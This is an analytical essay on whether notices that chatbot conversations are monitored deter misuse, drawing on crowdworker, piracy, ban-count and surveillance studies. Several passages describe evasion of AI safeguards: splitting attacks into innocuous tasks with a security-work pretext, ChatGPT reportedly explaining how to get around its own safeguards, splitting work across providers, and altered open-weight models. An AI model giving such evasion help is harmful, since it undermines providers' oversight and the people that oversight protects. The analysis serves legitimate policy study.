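Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, unintentionally came closer to testing a monitoring notice. In the summer of 2025, they gave 250 Americans a survey about drones and privacy. The consent form told participants that the researchers would record what they typed, where they clicked and how they moved the mouse. It did not say that the researchers were looking for AI use, and everyone was paid regardless.

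Under this notice, 8% of the 50 people who took the basic survey on Prolific showed signs of AI use, such as copying the questions and pasting in long answers, compared with 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had the same survey and notice, so the difference must come from who the workers were and what they expected to get away with. Two years earlier, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated AI use on Mechanical Turk at 33% to 46% for a summarising task.

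Xu and Malkin asked a separate group of 50 people on Prolific to agree not to use AI, and none of them showed signs of using it. Four people did in the basic survey, but the difference is too small to rule out chance. Everyone in the three Prolific groups denied using AI, including the five people who were flagged.

On Mechanical Turk, where asking seemed unlikely to work, the researchers disabled copy and paste for another 51 people. They estimate that at least 27.5% of them still used AI. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 83.7%, because most of the earlier detections had relied on copying and pasting. About 14% of the group submitted answers with no record of any typing, which never happened in the other groups. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people had altered or disabled the code on the page, which also stopped the recording. Another 29% gave useless answers, such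 as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data. Some workers may have replaced AI use with other ways of avoiding effort.

A request not to use AI can also lead the AI itself to decline the task. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three browsing agents (AI programs that operate web pages by themselves) to fill in the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts at the basic survey but none of 30 when the survey asked for people's own opinions without AI help. Perplexity's agent went from 21 completions to 7. In these cases the tool declined to help, but the person giving the orders was not deterred. When the researchers told the agents to avoid detection, Claude and Perplexity's agent were less likely to do even the basic survey.

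### A human judge or an AI judge

Experiments on workplace monitoring found that people resent being watched by an algorithm more than being watched by a person. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, made the same comparison with online workers and recorded how the workers behaved. In November 2024, the researchers paid 208 people on Prolific to write captions for 20 pictures. They told about half, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and told the others that a graduate student would. A caption in the top 30% earned a dollar.

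Workers pasted text into 20.1% of captions when they expected ChatGPT to judge them and 10.4% when they expected a person to. Pasting is only a rough sign of AI use. But when the researchers offered workers a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag their captions, more people in the ChatGPT group expected to be flagged.

The result is less certain than it appears, because 26 people who pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds produced roughly three quarters of all the pasted captions. The comparison is therefore close to comparing 11 habitual pasters among 103 people with 21 among 105. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

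If the effect is real, shame may explain it. Almog and colleagues connect it to work by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, which suggests that people are more honest with a human than with a machine. Workers with a human judge also said that a high score made them happier. But the workers may have been thinking about money, since nobody had forbidden AI and they could reasonably expect a person to mark down a caption that sounded like ChatGPT. Some people do penalize AI users, even at their own expense. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) describes an experiment in which 491 British adults could spend their own money to reduce other people's bonuses. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of people who had relied entirely on an AI model for a counting task.

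The experiment is weak evidence that telling chatbot users "our staff may read this conversation" would deter more misuse than telling them "our systems scan this conversation". However, the workers knew that someone would judge every caption, whereas chatbot users who know how many conversations there are may doubt that a person will read theirs.

### Telling people that cheating can be detected

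The only experiment that warned people about AI detection while they wrote with a chatbot was very small. For *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 friends and acquaintances write short opinion pieces about remote work, with a chatbot beside the page. Twelve saw a yellow banner saying "Your final submission will be analyzed by an AI detection tool", and the other nine did not.

The banner made almost no difference to how much the writers copied from the chatbot. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the warned writers averaged 0.953 and the others 0.978. In a second stage, 251 judges compared pairs of texts and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. Tabach calculates that chance would almost never produce this result, but the calculation treats all 1,999 judgements as independent when they concern only 41 texts. One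 or two writers with a livelier style could account for the difference.

The four-option model would predict this outcome. AI use was allowed and the banner mentioned no penalty, so the sanction s was close to zero, and a higher chance of detection would barely raise the expected penalty.

Experiments on older forms of student cheating are larger and involve real courses. Dench and Joyce (2022), in *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, ran a randomised trial of two messages about plagiarism. Telling students that teachers could detect plagiarism had little effect, but telling them they had been caught and were now on a watch list cut their later attempts by at least 65%.

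This is probably the most useful result for designing a monitoring notice. The general message resembles a line in a chatbot's privacy policy, and the personal one resembles a warning shown after a forbidden request. Students who receive the personal message also know that the monitoring works. But students are easier to deter than most chatbot users because the teacher knows their names and decides their grades. Some may also have learned to rewrite copied work well enough to escape the same checks, which would make the 65% too high.

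A threat can deter cheating before anyone has been caught. In *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues compared a stern warning with a traditional honour code in an online exam with 409 students. The warning significantly reduced cheating, while the honour code had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In *Do academic honesty statements work?*, Alm, Button and colleagues (2026) likewise found that honesty statements, which students had to read and accept, made no significant difference to exam results.

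Tabach mentions two earlier studies of plagiarism software that fit this pattern. Among medical students, plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% over successive year groups after the school introduced the software together with penalties. At the University of Botswana, where students were warned about the software, plagiarism fell only from 20.5% to 16.2%. Differences between the two universities could explain much of that contrast.

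Together, the student studies suggest that people respond much more to a consequence than to detection alone. One large experiment complicates this. In *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance*, Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2026) paid 1,232 people online to solve anagrams and showed most of them one of 45 encouraging messages, such as "It's up to you how you tackle these challenges". The messages aimed to motivate people, whereas a typical warning aims to enforce a rule.

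The share of people who cheated on every anagram fell from 33% to 19%, and the share who never cheated rose from 53% to 63%. The share who cheated on some but not all therefore rose from 14% to 18%, so part of the improvement came from people cheating less rather than stopping. Messages based on different psychological theories worked about equally well. Mukherjee and colleagues compared them with no message, so pausing to read something friendly may have been enough. A fall in cheating after a monitoring notice would therefore not prove that fear caused it.

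None of these trials in real courses concerned AI. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, asked students at a selective American college how much they would use AI under different policies, and the students expected to use it less under stricter ones. More than 80% of students there already used AI, and many didn't fully know the rules. Students' predictions about hypothetical policies are weak evidence of how they would behave under real ones.

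### Conversations that users knew would be recorded

Some researchers have offered free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to record and publish the conversations. The best-known collections are WildChat, which came from a free site running OpenAI's models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations with 25 different models. Users did not need an account, but they accepted the terms before typing anything, which gave them more direct notice than most commercial chatbots do.

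Many users wrote offensive things even though they had agreed to have their conversations published without their names. Automated filters flagged about 10% of users' messages as toxic in the million-conversation release of WildChat, and about 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Most of this material was sexual, and much of it was probably lawful fiction, so these are not rates of serious misuse. But they show that logging conversations without identifying users does not stop misuse, or keep people from typing things they would not want their names on.

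How much misuse the notice prevents is unknown, because neither site ran a version without it. If 10% of messages were toxic with the notice, the figure without it might have been 11% or 30%. The data also leave out anyone who read the terms and closed the page.

Later releases of WildChat are bigger but have the same gap. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection has grown to 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, about 95% of whom had only one conversation. With so few returning users, it is of little use for studying whether people forget the notice or grow bolder as nothing happens to them.

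Karnam and colleagues argue that WildChat's users may behave differently because they know that others will see their conversations. They instead asked 300 ChatGPT users to donate their histories. Most of these users presumably wrote their messages without expecting a researcher to ask for them. The donated conversations averaged six exchanges, compared with 2.6 for a sample of WildChat's regular users.

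The donors can't serve as the missing group without a notice, and the difference can't be credited to recording. They were using a different product, often for years, and had agreed to hand over their histories. Someone who had used ChatGPT to write scam emails would presumably have turned down the few dollars on offer, so the donated collection probably understates misuse. A lower rate of toxic messages there would not mean that the WildChat notice had encouraged toxic messages.

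### What the providers count

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The first figure below was published in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), the second in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and the most recent in 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The figures for late 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page on No AI Lockout's campaign site that quotes Anthropic's disclosures.

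| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans of Claude accounts fell by 37% in the first half of 2025 and were more than 16 times as high a year later. These figures are poor evidence of changes in users' behavior, because Claude gained users and Anthropic changed its detection methods. One determined spammer can also account for thousands of bans by opening thousands of accounts.

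The grounds for a ban may also have widened. In 2025 the page mentioned only violations of the usage policy. By July 2026 it also listed violations of the terms of service and of the policy on supported regions, which limits where people may use Claude. The 11.4 million could therefore include people who used Claude harmlessly from an unsupported country.

The figures also don't show how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 11% of those that users appealed, compared with about 3% in the previous half-year. Around 96% of banned users never appealed. Some knew they had broken the rules, some were probably automated accounts, and some may have been innocent people who switched to another chatbot.

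The most useful number for judging a notice would be the share of warned users who break the rules again. Anthropic's page lists warnings among the company's possible responses but has no count of them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has figures for government requests and child-safety reports but no total for bans or warnings.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are easier to interpret, because many do not depend on anyone's judgement. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 84% came from matching uploads against known files. If a provider kept using the same list of files, a fall in matches per user after a new notice would at least mean people were uploading fewer of those files. OpenAI's total was more than eight times as high, but ChatGPT has far more users, so the gap does not show whose notices work better.

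Police referrals are harder to track over time. OpenAI loosened its criteria in 2026, which could increase referrals even if users made no more threats. Rijo reports that the company may now also end chats fixated on violence. Ending a chat early leaves fewer messages for a classifier to flag, and may stop the user before they have revealed enough to justify a referral.

Counts that depend on human review can also reflect how many reviewers a company employs. OpenAI had too few reviewers to keep up with the disturbing chats, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. If a team can handle only a fixed number of cases a week, it will issue about the same number of bans whether misuse doubles or halves.

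### Thirty missing requests

Suppose a provider avoids these problems by keeping its classifier, rules and number of users constant. It introduces a monitoring notice, and flagged requests fall from 100 a day to 70. This doesn't show that the notice prevented 30 acts of misuse a day, because the same fall could happen in several ways.

| What became of the missing 30 | Flagged by the provider | Misuse still happening anywhere |
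|---|---|---|
| Users gave up | 70 | 70 |
| Users disguised the requests | 70 | 100 |
| Users took them to another service | 70 | 100 |
| Ten of each | 70 | 90 |

The provider would see 70 in every row, even though the notice worked fully as intended in the first row and prevented no misuse in the second and third. In the earlier example of three users, visible misuse fell to zero even though two of them continued misusing the system.

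Some of the missing 30 may never have been misuse. If the classifier had been flagging novelists who wrote about murder, and the notice scared them off the subject, flagged requests would fall without any drop in misuse. The provider would then be counting lost legitimate use as a benefit of the notice.

The classifier also rarely stays the same. In November 2026, OpenAI announced both its new ChatGPT warnings and a more accurate classifier for finding abuse images. The classifier alone should roughly halve the number of flagged images, so someone who simply compares flags before and after that month could mistake its effect for that of the warnings.

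Showing the notice to a random half of users would solve this last problem, because any change in the classifier would affect both halves. This would establish that the notice caused the drop, but not where the requests went.

A provider could look for disguised requests by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations from each half. If the notice had only taught users to rephrase, reviewers should find more disguised requests in the half that saw it. But misuse is rare, so the sample would have to be large. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contained a disguised request, reviewers would have to read about a million to find 100, and they would still miss the best-disguised ones.

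Requests that move elsewhere are even harder to trace. An account that goes quiet might belong to someone who gave up or to someone who now uses another chatbot. A user who continues to make only harmless requests may also have taken the harmful ones elsewhere. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, explains that malicious groups may use different AI models at different points in their work. Such a group could keep using ChatGPT for translation and use a competitor's model for the incriminating step. OpenAI could learn of that step if the competitor shared its records, but no provider would have records of it if the group ran a model on its own computer.

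## How watched users hide or move elsewhere

A provider's own records seldom show what users did after they stopped sending it a request, but surveys and court cases sometimes do. The best-studied online example is the illegal sharing of music and films. In France, copyright holders monitored some illegal ways of getting files and not others, so researchers could study whether people switched to the unmonitored ones. Many people think file sharing is harmless, so it is more like using AI to write a student essay when that is forbidden than like using it for fraud.

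### Warning letters to French file sharers

In 2009, France passed the Hadopi law, named after the agency that enforces it. When copyright holders first caught someone sharing files illegally, the agency emailed a warning. After a second offence it sent a registered letter. After a third within a year, it could refer the case to a criminal court, which could suspend the person's internet account for up to a month. The law covered only peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers send files to one another. People could instead use illegal download sites, which the agency did not monitor.

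Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, point out that a graduated response law attaches almost no penalty to the first offence. Suppose someone plans to use the monitored networks until the first warning and then stop. If the networks are worth e a year more to this person than the alternatives, the plan is worth e ÷ (r + d) more than never using them, where r is the rate at which the person discounts the future and d is the perceived yearly rate of detection. With e at 10 and r at 0.05, raising d from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the gain from 67 to 18, but no value of d cuts it to zero. In this model, the only effect of a higher perceived risk is that people share less to delay the warning, and nobody is deterred from starting.

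A later theoretical paper by the same researchers, *Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy*, found that a higher chance of detection can even increase piracy, possibly because people who expect to lose access soon have less reason to hold back now. An AI provider that responds to a first violation with only a warning creates similar incentives. OpenAI's 24-hour pause for people who seek abuse material at least attaches a small penalty to the first violation.

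Arnold and colleagues tested their model with a survey of 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. Of these, 22% used the monitored networks illegally and 30% used unmonitored channels. On average, respondents put the chance of being caught at 36%. About one in six users of the monitored networks had received a warning, and penalties were far rarer. The agency sent about 2.4 million first warnings in its early years, but by December 2013 only 54 cases had led to legal action.

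People who rated the risk of detection ten points higher were one percentage point less likely to use the monitored networks. But people who share files without being caught may lower their estimate of the risk, which would produce the same pattern without any deterrence. To avoid this problem, Arnold and colleagues used only differences in perceived risk that came from a misunderstanding of the law, the belief that the agency also monitored people who swapped hard drives. The effect was then no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that perceived risk has no real deterrent effect.

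That conclusion is too strong. The new estimate was larger, with use falling by about five percentage points when risk rose by ten, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could plausibly be anything from an 11-point drop to a 1-point rise.

The survey showed no general sign that people replaced monitored networks with unmonitored channels. The 68% of respondents who wrongly thought the agency monitored direct downloads were less likely to use them, so some may have avoided an unmonitored channel because of that mistake.

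The result was different among the 41% who had many friends or relatives who shared files illegally. Those who used unmonitored channels seemed somewhat less likely to also use the monitored networks. Arnold and colleagues suggest that friends pass on information about alternatives. This is plausible, but the estimate is imprecise, and a one-time survey can't show that anyone switched because of the law. Some of these people may always have preferred download sites.

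*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) was more favourable to the law. It compared iTunes sales in France with sales in five other European countries. After March 2009, French sales of single tracks were 22.5% higher than expected from the trend in the other countries. The gain was 30% for rap and hip-hop, which were often pirated, and 7% for a group of less pirated genres that included classical music and jazz. We would expect this pattern if pirates were becoming customers, although with only six countries the 30% figure could easily be chance. The four major record labels supplied the data, and an industry body paid Danaher to present the results.

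The letters can't have caused the initial rise in sales, because the agency sent the first ones about 18 months after the rise began. Sales rose while parliament was debating the law and newspapers were covering the argument. Arnold and colleagues think the publicity taught people about legal ways to get music. It could also have frightened people who thought the law was already in force. Either way, the announcement seems to have had an effect before enforcement began.

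The two studies are compatible, because someone can buy more songs and still pirate others. French listeners who gave up file sharing could buy the same music legally. Some people who misuse AI have a similar lawful alternative, such as a student who could ask for permitted feedback on a draft, but a fraudster has no lawful way to get help with a scam. The French sales figures are therefore a poor guide to how fraudsters would respond to a monitoring notice.

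### A banned user who came back

The Tumbler Ridge case shows how someone can return to a monitored service after a ban. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence, and human reviewers examined it. Mother Jones (2026) reports that employees debated whether to refer the case to the police and that company leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account without telling the police.

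*OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting* (Shankar) says that some employees had reportedly urged the company to report the account. OpenAI defended its decision not to, arguing that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits filed later allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

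The user opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return, including people banned for violent activities, did not detect her. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, and then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She then killed herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

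In her letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, prioritizing those who pose the highest risk. OpenAI would also periodically review the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence, and direct users in distress to local help. These promises added to the looser criteria for police referrals and the direct contact for Canadian police. O'Leary did not say how often banned users return or how many of them OpenAI catches, so outsiders can't tell whether this failure was unusual.

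A ban is stronger than most monitoring notices because it shows the user that the company has noticed her in particular and acted. In this case it was only a minor inconvenience, since she could open another account. She may also have inferred that the company would not call the police. A police visit would have been a much more serious consequence, though nobody knows whether it would have prevented the attack. Officers had been to her home before and had once confiscated guns, which they later returned.

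She may also have eventually moved to another service. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to lawsuits by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia. The company told the court that ChatGPT had refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times. OpenAI also said she had complained about newer versions of ChatGPT and written that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

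OpenAI is the defendant and has an interest in showing that its safeguards worked. Even if its account is accurate, a 90% drop in her use of ChatGPT doesn't show that she became less dangerous, because she may have continued the same conversations elsewhere. The reason she gave, after a series of cautious answers, was that she disliked the newer versions, not that she feared a reviewer. Refusals can therefore drive people away from a service even if they never think about monitoring.

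Mother Jones also reports that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards. If so, a user who wants to hide may not need the technical skill or knowledgeable friends that many of the French file sharers needed.

This is one case, and it became public because it ended in a massacre. People who stopped after a ban don't make the news. But an anonymous threat-assessment specialist with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get around bans on various platforms and continue. In one recent case, a banned person used a chatbot to produce threats and sent them to victims from at least ten email accounts. The specialist mostly sees people who persist, so the remark doesn't show what share of banned users return. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

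Some people who feel threatened by a chatbot user don't trust a ban to last. In *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a woman identified as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI cut off one user and ensure that he had not created new accounts. OpenAI could check this only if it could link a new account to him. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would also require everyone else to identify themselves.

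### Groups that expect to be watched

Organised groups are less likely than individuals to learn anything from a monitoring notice. The Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in August 2026 had already tried to hide their location. In a June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who spread the work over many accounts and soon abandoned each one, so losing an account would have mattered little.

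Other groups disguise the purpose of their requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to target about 30 organisations. The group split its attacks into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and claimed to be doing legitimate security work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the next ten days as it worked out the extent of the operation. The disguise delayed detection but did not prevent it, presumably because the requests showed a pattern when viewed together, even where each looked innocent.

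The Chinese state-sponsored group could have run capable Chinese open-weight models on its own machines, where no American company would see its work, but it used Claude. Perhaps Claude was enough better to justify the risk, or the group didn't think Anthropic would catch it.

Some users resort to fraud to stay on a service they can't replace. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of almost 700 per account, to train their own models on its answers. The companies couldn't switch to a free substitute because they wanted Claude's own answers.

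Groups can also split their work between companies. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. OpenAI couldn't see the finished videos and the other company couldn't see the planning, so each might have judged its own part harmless.

Google's reports suggest that hiding has become more deliberate. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes government-backed hackers who mostly tried simple measures, such as resending a refused request to Gemini, without success. In November 2025, Google reported hackers who gave a respectable reason for their requests and got some of the help they wanted. But Google may have become better at recognising such cases, so the two reports don't prove that the hackers changed.

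Companies can report only the groups they caught. These reports are good evidence that some users hide and that hiding sometimes fails, but they can't show how often hiding succeeds or whether a monitoring notice makes it more common.

### Personal AI accounts at work

Employees who want to avoid their employer's monitoring can use a personal AI account. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, over half of the employees who used AI at work said they had hidden it, for example by presenting its output as their own. Almost half said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's rules. Some had pasted confidential company information into public chatbots, which can do harm, but much of the other rule-breaking was probably minor.

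Netskope, which sells software for monitoring AI use at work, reported in January 2026 that 47% of people who used generative AI at its customers' workplaces did so through personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The 2026 shares add up to 109%, so at least 9% of users had both kinds of account.

These figures come from workplaces that had bought monitoring software, where personal use may be unusually low. But they suggest many employees used personal accounts because they had nothing better. Once they were given a good alternative, many switched to an account their employer could monitor, which is displacement in the opposite direction. Employers had also had time to block personal accounts, so a better alternative may not explain the whole drop.

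People who keep a personal account despite having an approved one are more likely to be avoiding their employer, but they may just be avoiding an inconvenient login. Neither Netskope's figures nor the survey can separate these motives, so they don't show how many employees a monitoring notice would drive away.

An employee who switches to a personal ChatGPT account avoids the employer's monitoring but not OpenAI's. OpenAI may even see more of the conversation after the switch. An AI industry source told Mother Jones that business accounts are often "a total blind spot" for AI companies, which sell them partly by promising to look inside only in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but the source doubted that companies have much incentive to do so. Another source described about six recent threat cases, most of which involved possible workplace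 violence in companies.

Who needs to see workplace misuse therefore matters. If an employee leaks trade secrets, the employer has the most reason to look. If an employee is planning to attack a colleague, a consumer account that OpenAI scans might give a better chance of a warning than an approved account that nobody reads.

### Altered models and private services

Someone who leaves every monitored service can still run an open-weight model. The original versions usually refuse some harmful requests, but anyone with the files can alter them to refuse fewer, and many people share altered versions publicly. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj analysed 8,608 collections of model files on public sites and tested 20 models altered in this way. On average, these complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unaltered models.

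An altered model that agrees to help may still give a wrong or useless answer. People also download altered models for lawful reasons. A novelist may be tired of refusals, and a security researcher may need a model that will discuss attacks. The number of altered models shows that people can easily find a substitute for ChatGPT or Claude, but not how many people left those services because of monitoring.

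The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, but they are large and need expensive hardware, so someone working alone at home usually has to use a smaller model. Those smaller models are only modestly less capable. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming card could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

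That lag matters more for some tasks than others. A scam message or a student essay doesn't get harder to write from one year to the next. Open-weight models that run at home can probably already write both well, so a better commercial model would add little. For these kinds of misuse, the main obstacle to moving is setting up the model, and software that installs one in a few clicks has made that easy.

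Hacking into a well-defended organisation is different, because a group using an older model may be attacking systems that defenders have checked with a newer one. Small differences in model quality also matter more in long tasks. A model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time gets through 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model that completes each step correctly 97% of the time. Skilled groups with difficult aims therefore have more reason to stay on a monitored service and hide their activity than fraudsters who only need fluent text.

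Services marketed as private are easier to use than a downloaded model, but they differ in what they hide. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai forwards conversations to model makers without the user's IP address, so they receive the text without knowing who wrote it. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025 that runs open-weight models and keeps no logs of conversations. The model can still refuse a harmful request on both services. A private service mainly removes the later steps, in which a reviewer reads the conversation and the company bans or reports the user.

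Most people probably choose such services for ordinary privacy reasons, and the companies advertise them that way. A monitoring notice on ChatGPT could lead worried but harmless users to switch to these services, along with people planning misuse. A rise in the services' popularity would therefore be weak evidence that misuse had moved there.

Services that criminals advertise to each other are less reliable. Google reported in February 2026 that one hacking tool, sold as an independent AI running on its own servers, used several commercial products, including Gemini. Buyers who thought they had escaped monitoring were sending their requests to the companies they wanted to avoid. If such frauds are common, people without the skill to run a model themselves have good reason to distrust these services.

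### Does displacement cancel the benefit?

When a notice moves misuse elsewhere, the total harm can rise or fall. Suppose that 100 people misuse a monitored service, that each would do one unit of harm, and that the provider stops 20 of them before they do any. The total harm is 80 units. Now suppose that all 100 move to a substitute where nobody stops them, and that harm is proportional to a tool's usefulness. If the substitute is 90% as useful as the original service, the harm rises to 90 units. If it is only 60% as useful, the harm falls to 60. Moving everyone increases the harm only if the substitute's relative usefulness is greater than the share of misuse that the provider fails to stop, which is 80% in this example.

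A notice would probably make some people give up. With the 90% substitute, the harm stays below 80 if at least 12 of the 100 give up and the rest move. Displacement is less likely to increase harm when the provider rarely stops misuse. If the provider stopped only 5 of the 100, the harm before the notice would be 95, and moving everyone to the 90% substitute would reduce it to 90 even if nobody gave up.

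The pessimistic view that displacement cancels the benefit is most convincing for fraud and other misuse that needs only good text, because the substitutes are nearly as useful. A fraudster who repeats the same scam can also spread the effort of setting up a substitute over many victims. A Canadian law-enforcement source made a related criticism of the ban OpenAI imposed before the Tumbler Ridge attack, telling Mother Jones that it looked like a way to limit corporate risk and let the person "go use some alternative chatbot".

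The more hopeful view has some support from France, where legal sales rose and there was no general shift to unmonitored channels. Street crime also moves to neighbouring areas less often than people might expect. A student or curious user who would need to find, install and learn another model may not bother. But there is less to stop AI users from switching than there was in France, where many users wrongly thought the agency monitored the alternatives too. Anyone who downloads a model and disconnects from the internet can see that no company is receiving the conversation.

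Heavy users are sometimes easier to deter than casual ones. American record companies sued individual file sharers in 2003 and 2004, and Arnold and colleagues cite research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that found the lawsuits had a much greater effect on people who shared many files than on those who shared few. The lawsuits mainly targeted heavy sharers, so they had more to fear. Danaher and colleagues add that a substantial amount of illegal music remained available afterwards. A monitoring notice might similarly have some effect on persistent violators if it made a serious penalty seem likely for them in particular.

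Losing sight of misuse does harm only if the provider would have acted on what it saw. OpenAI would now report an account like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first one, so a notice that persuades people like her to go elsewhere would do more harm now than before. Better reviews and referrals therefore make a provider's warnings more credible, but they also increase the harm done if those warnings drive dangerous users away.

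## What monitoring costs ordinary users

A monitoring notice also reaches people who aren't misusing the system. Some of them may stop asking about a symptom, a debt or the plot of a violent novel because they worry a stranger might read the question. Researchers call this loss of lawful, harmless activity a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when much of the world learned about online surveillance within a few days.

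### Searching and reading after the Snowden revelations

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. They described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. The agency's slides dated its collection from Google to January 2009, so the monitoring was years old and only people's knowledge of it had changed. The leak was therefore roughly equivalent to a monitoring notice, although far more alarming than a line on a help page.

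In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Marthews and Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after that date. Some terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Others were embarrassing topics or the year's most popular searches. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government or with a friend.

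After the revelations, Google's index of search volume fell by about 10% for terms that raters thought more likely than average to cause trouble with the government. The fall was 5% in another version of the paper. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend fell slightly outside the United States but not inside it. The same comparison for June 2012 showed no such change, so the time of year can't explain the fall. However, Google publishes only a relative index, not the number of searches, and the news affected every country, so none can serve as a control. Some people may have switched to a more private search engine, but not many, since DuckDuckGo had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

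In 2016, the legal scholar Penney applied the same idea to Wikipedia. He counted monthly views of 48 English articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. Views dropped at once by over 30%. The drop was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, whose views had spiked twice because of wars in Gaza. Before the revelations, total views had been growing by about 41,000 a month, but afterwards they shrank by about 26,000 a month.

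Surveillance may explain only part of the drop, because other articles lost readers too.

| Articles | Immediate drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 terrorism articles on the most sensitive topics | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% (not significant) |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% (not significant) |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The extra drop in views of the terrorism articles is 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the comparison. Correcting for correlation between neighbouring months reduces the drop for the security articles to 7% and barely changes the drop for the terrorism articles. Penney infers a chilling effect because views of the closely related articles did not fall significantly. But he analysed each group separately, and finding a significant drop in only one group doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

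The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's methods but points out that he counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were gradually moving to phones. That could explain some of the long decline after June, though views of Wikipedia's most popular articles stayed fairly steady over the same period. Part of the June drop may also have been interest returning to normal after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which probably drew readers to articles about terrorism. This second objection applies less to the Google result, because Marthews and Tucker still found a fall when they compared only the five weeks on either side of 6 June.

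It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. Penney thinks it may have been permanent, but he cites Preibusch, who studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and found that people's new privacy habits "faded quickly".

Together, the studies suggest that some people avoided lawful searches and reading, reducing activity on sensitive subjects by perhaps 5% to 10%. The studies measured reactions to monitoring that was publicized worldwide and carried out by a government that can prosecute people, so a company's notice about quality reviewers would probably have a smaller effect. A notice that mentions the police might have an effect closer to the one measured.

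A general notice may also chill people less than a personal one. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 review by Marthews and Tucker, concludes that mass surveillance has a meaningful effect, but it discusses a common argument that a driver might panic on seeing a parked police car and yet hardly care about mass surveillance, which isn't aimed at anyone in particular. If personal attention does matter more, a warning that appears only after a suspicious request should burden ordinary users less than a banner in every chat, except for those whose harmless requests trigger it.

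### What people tell chatbots

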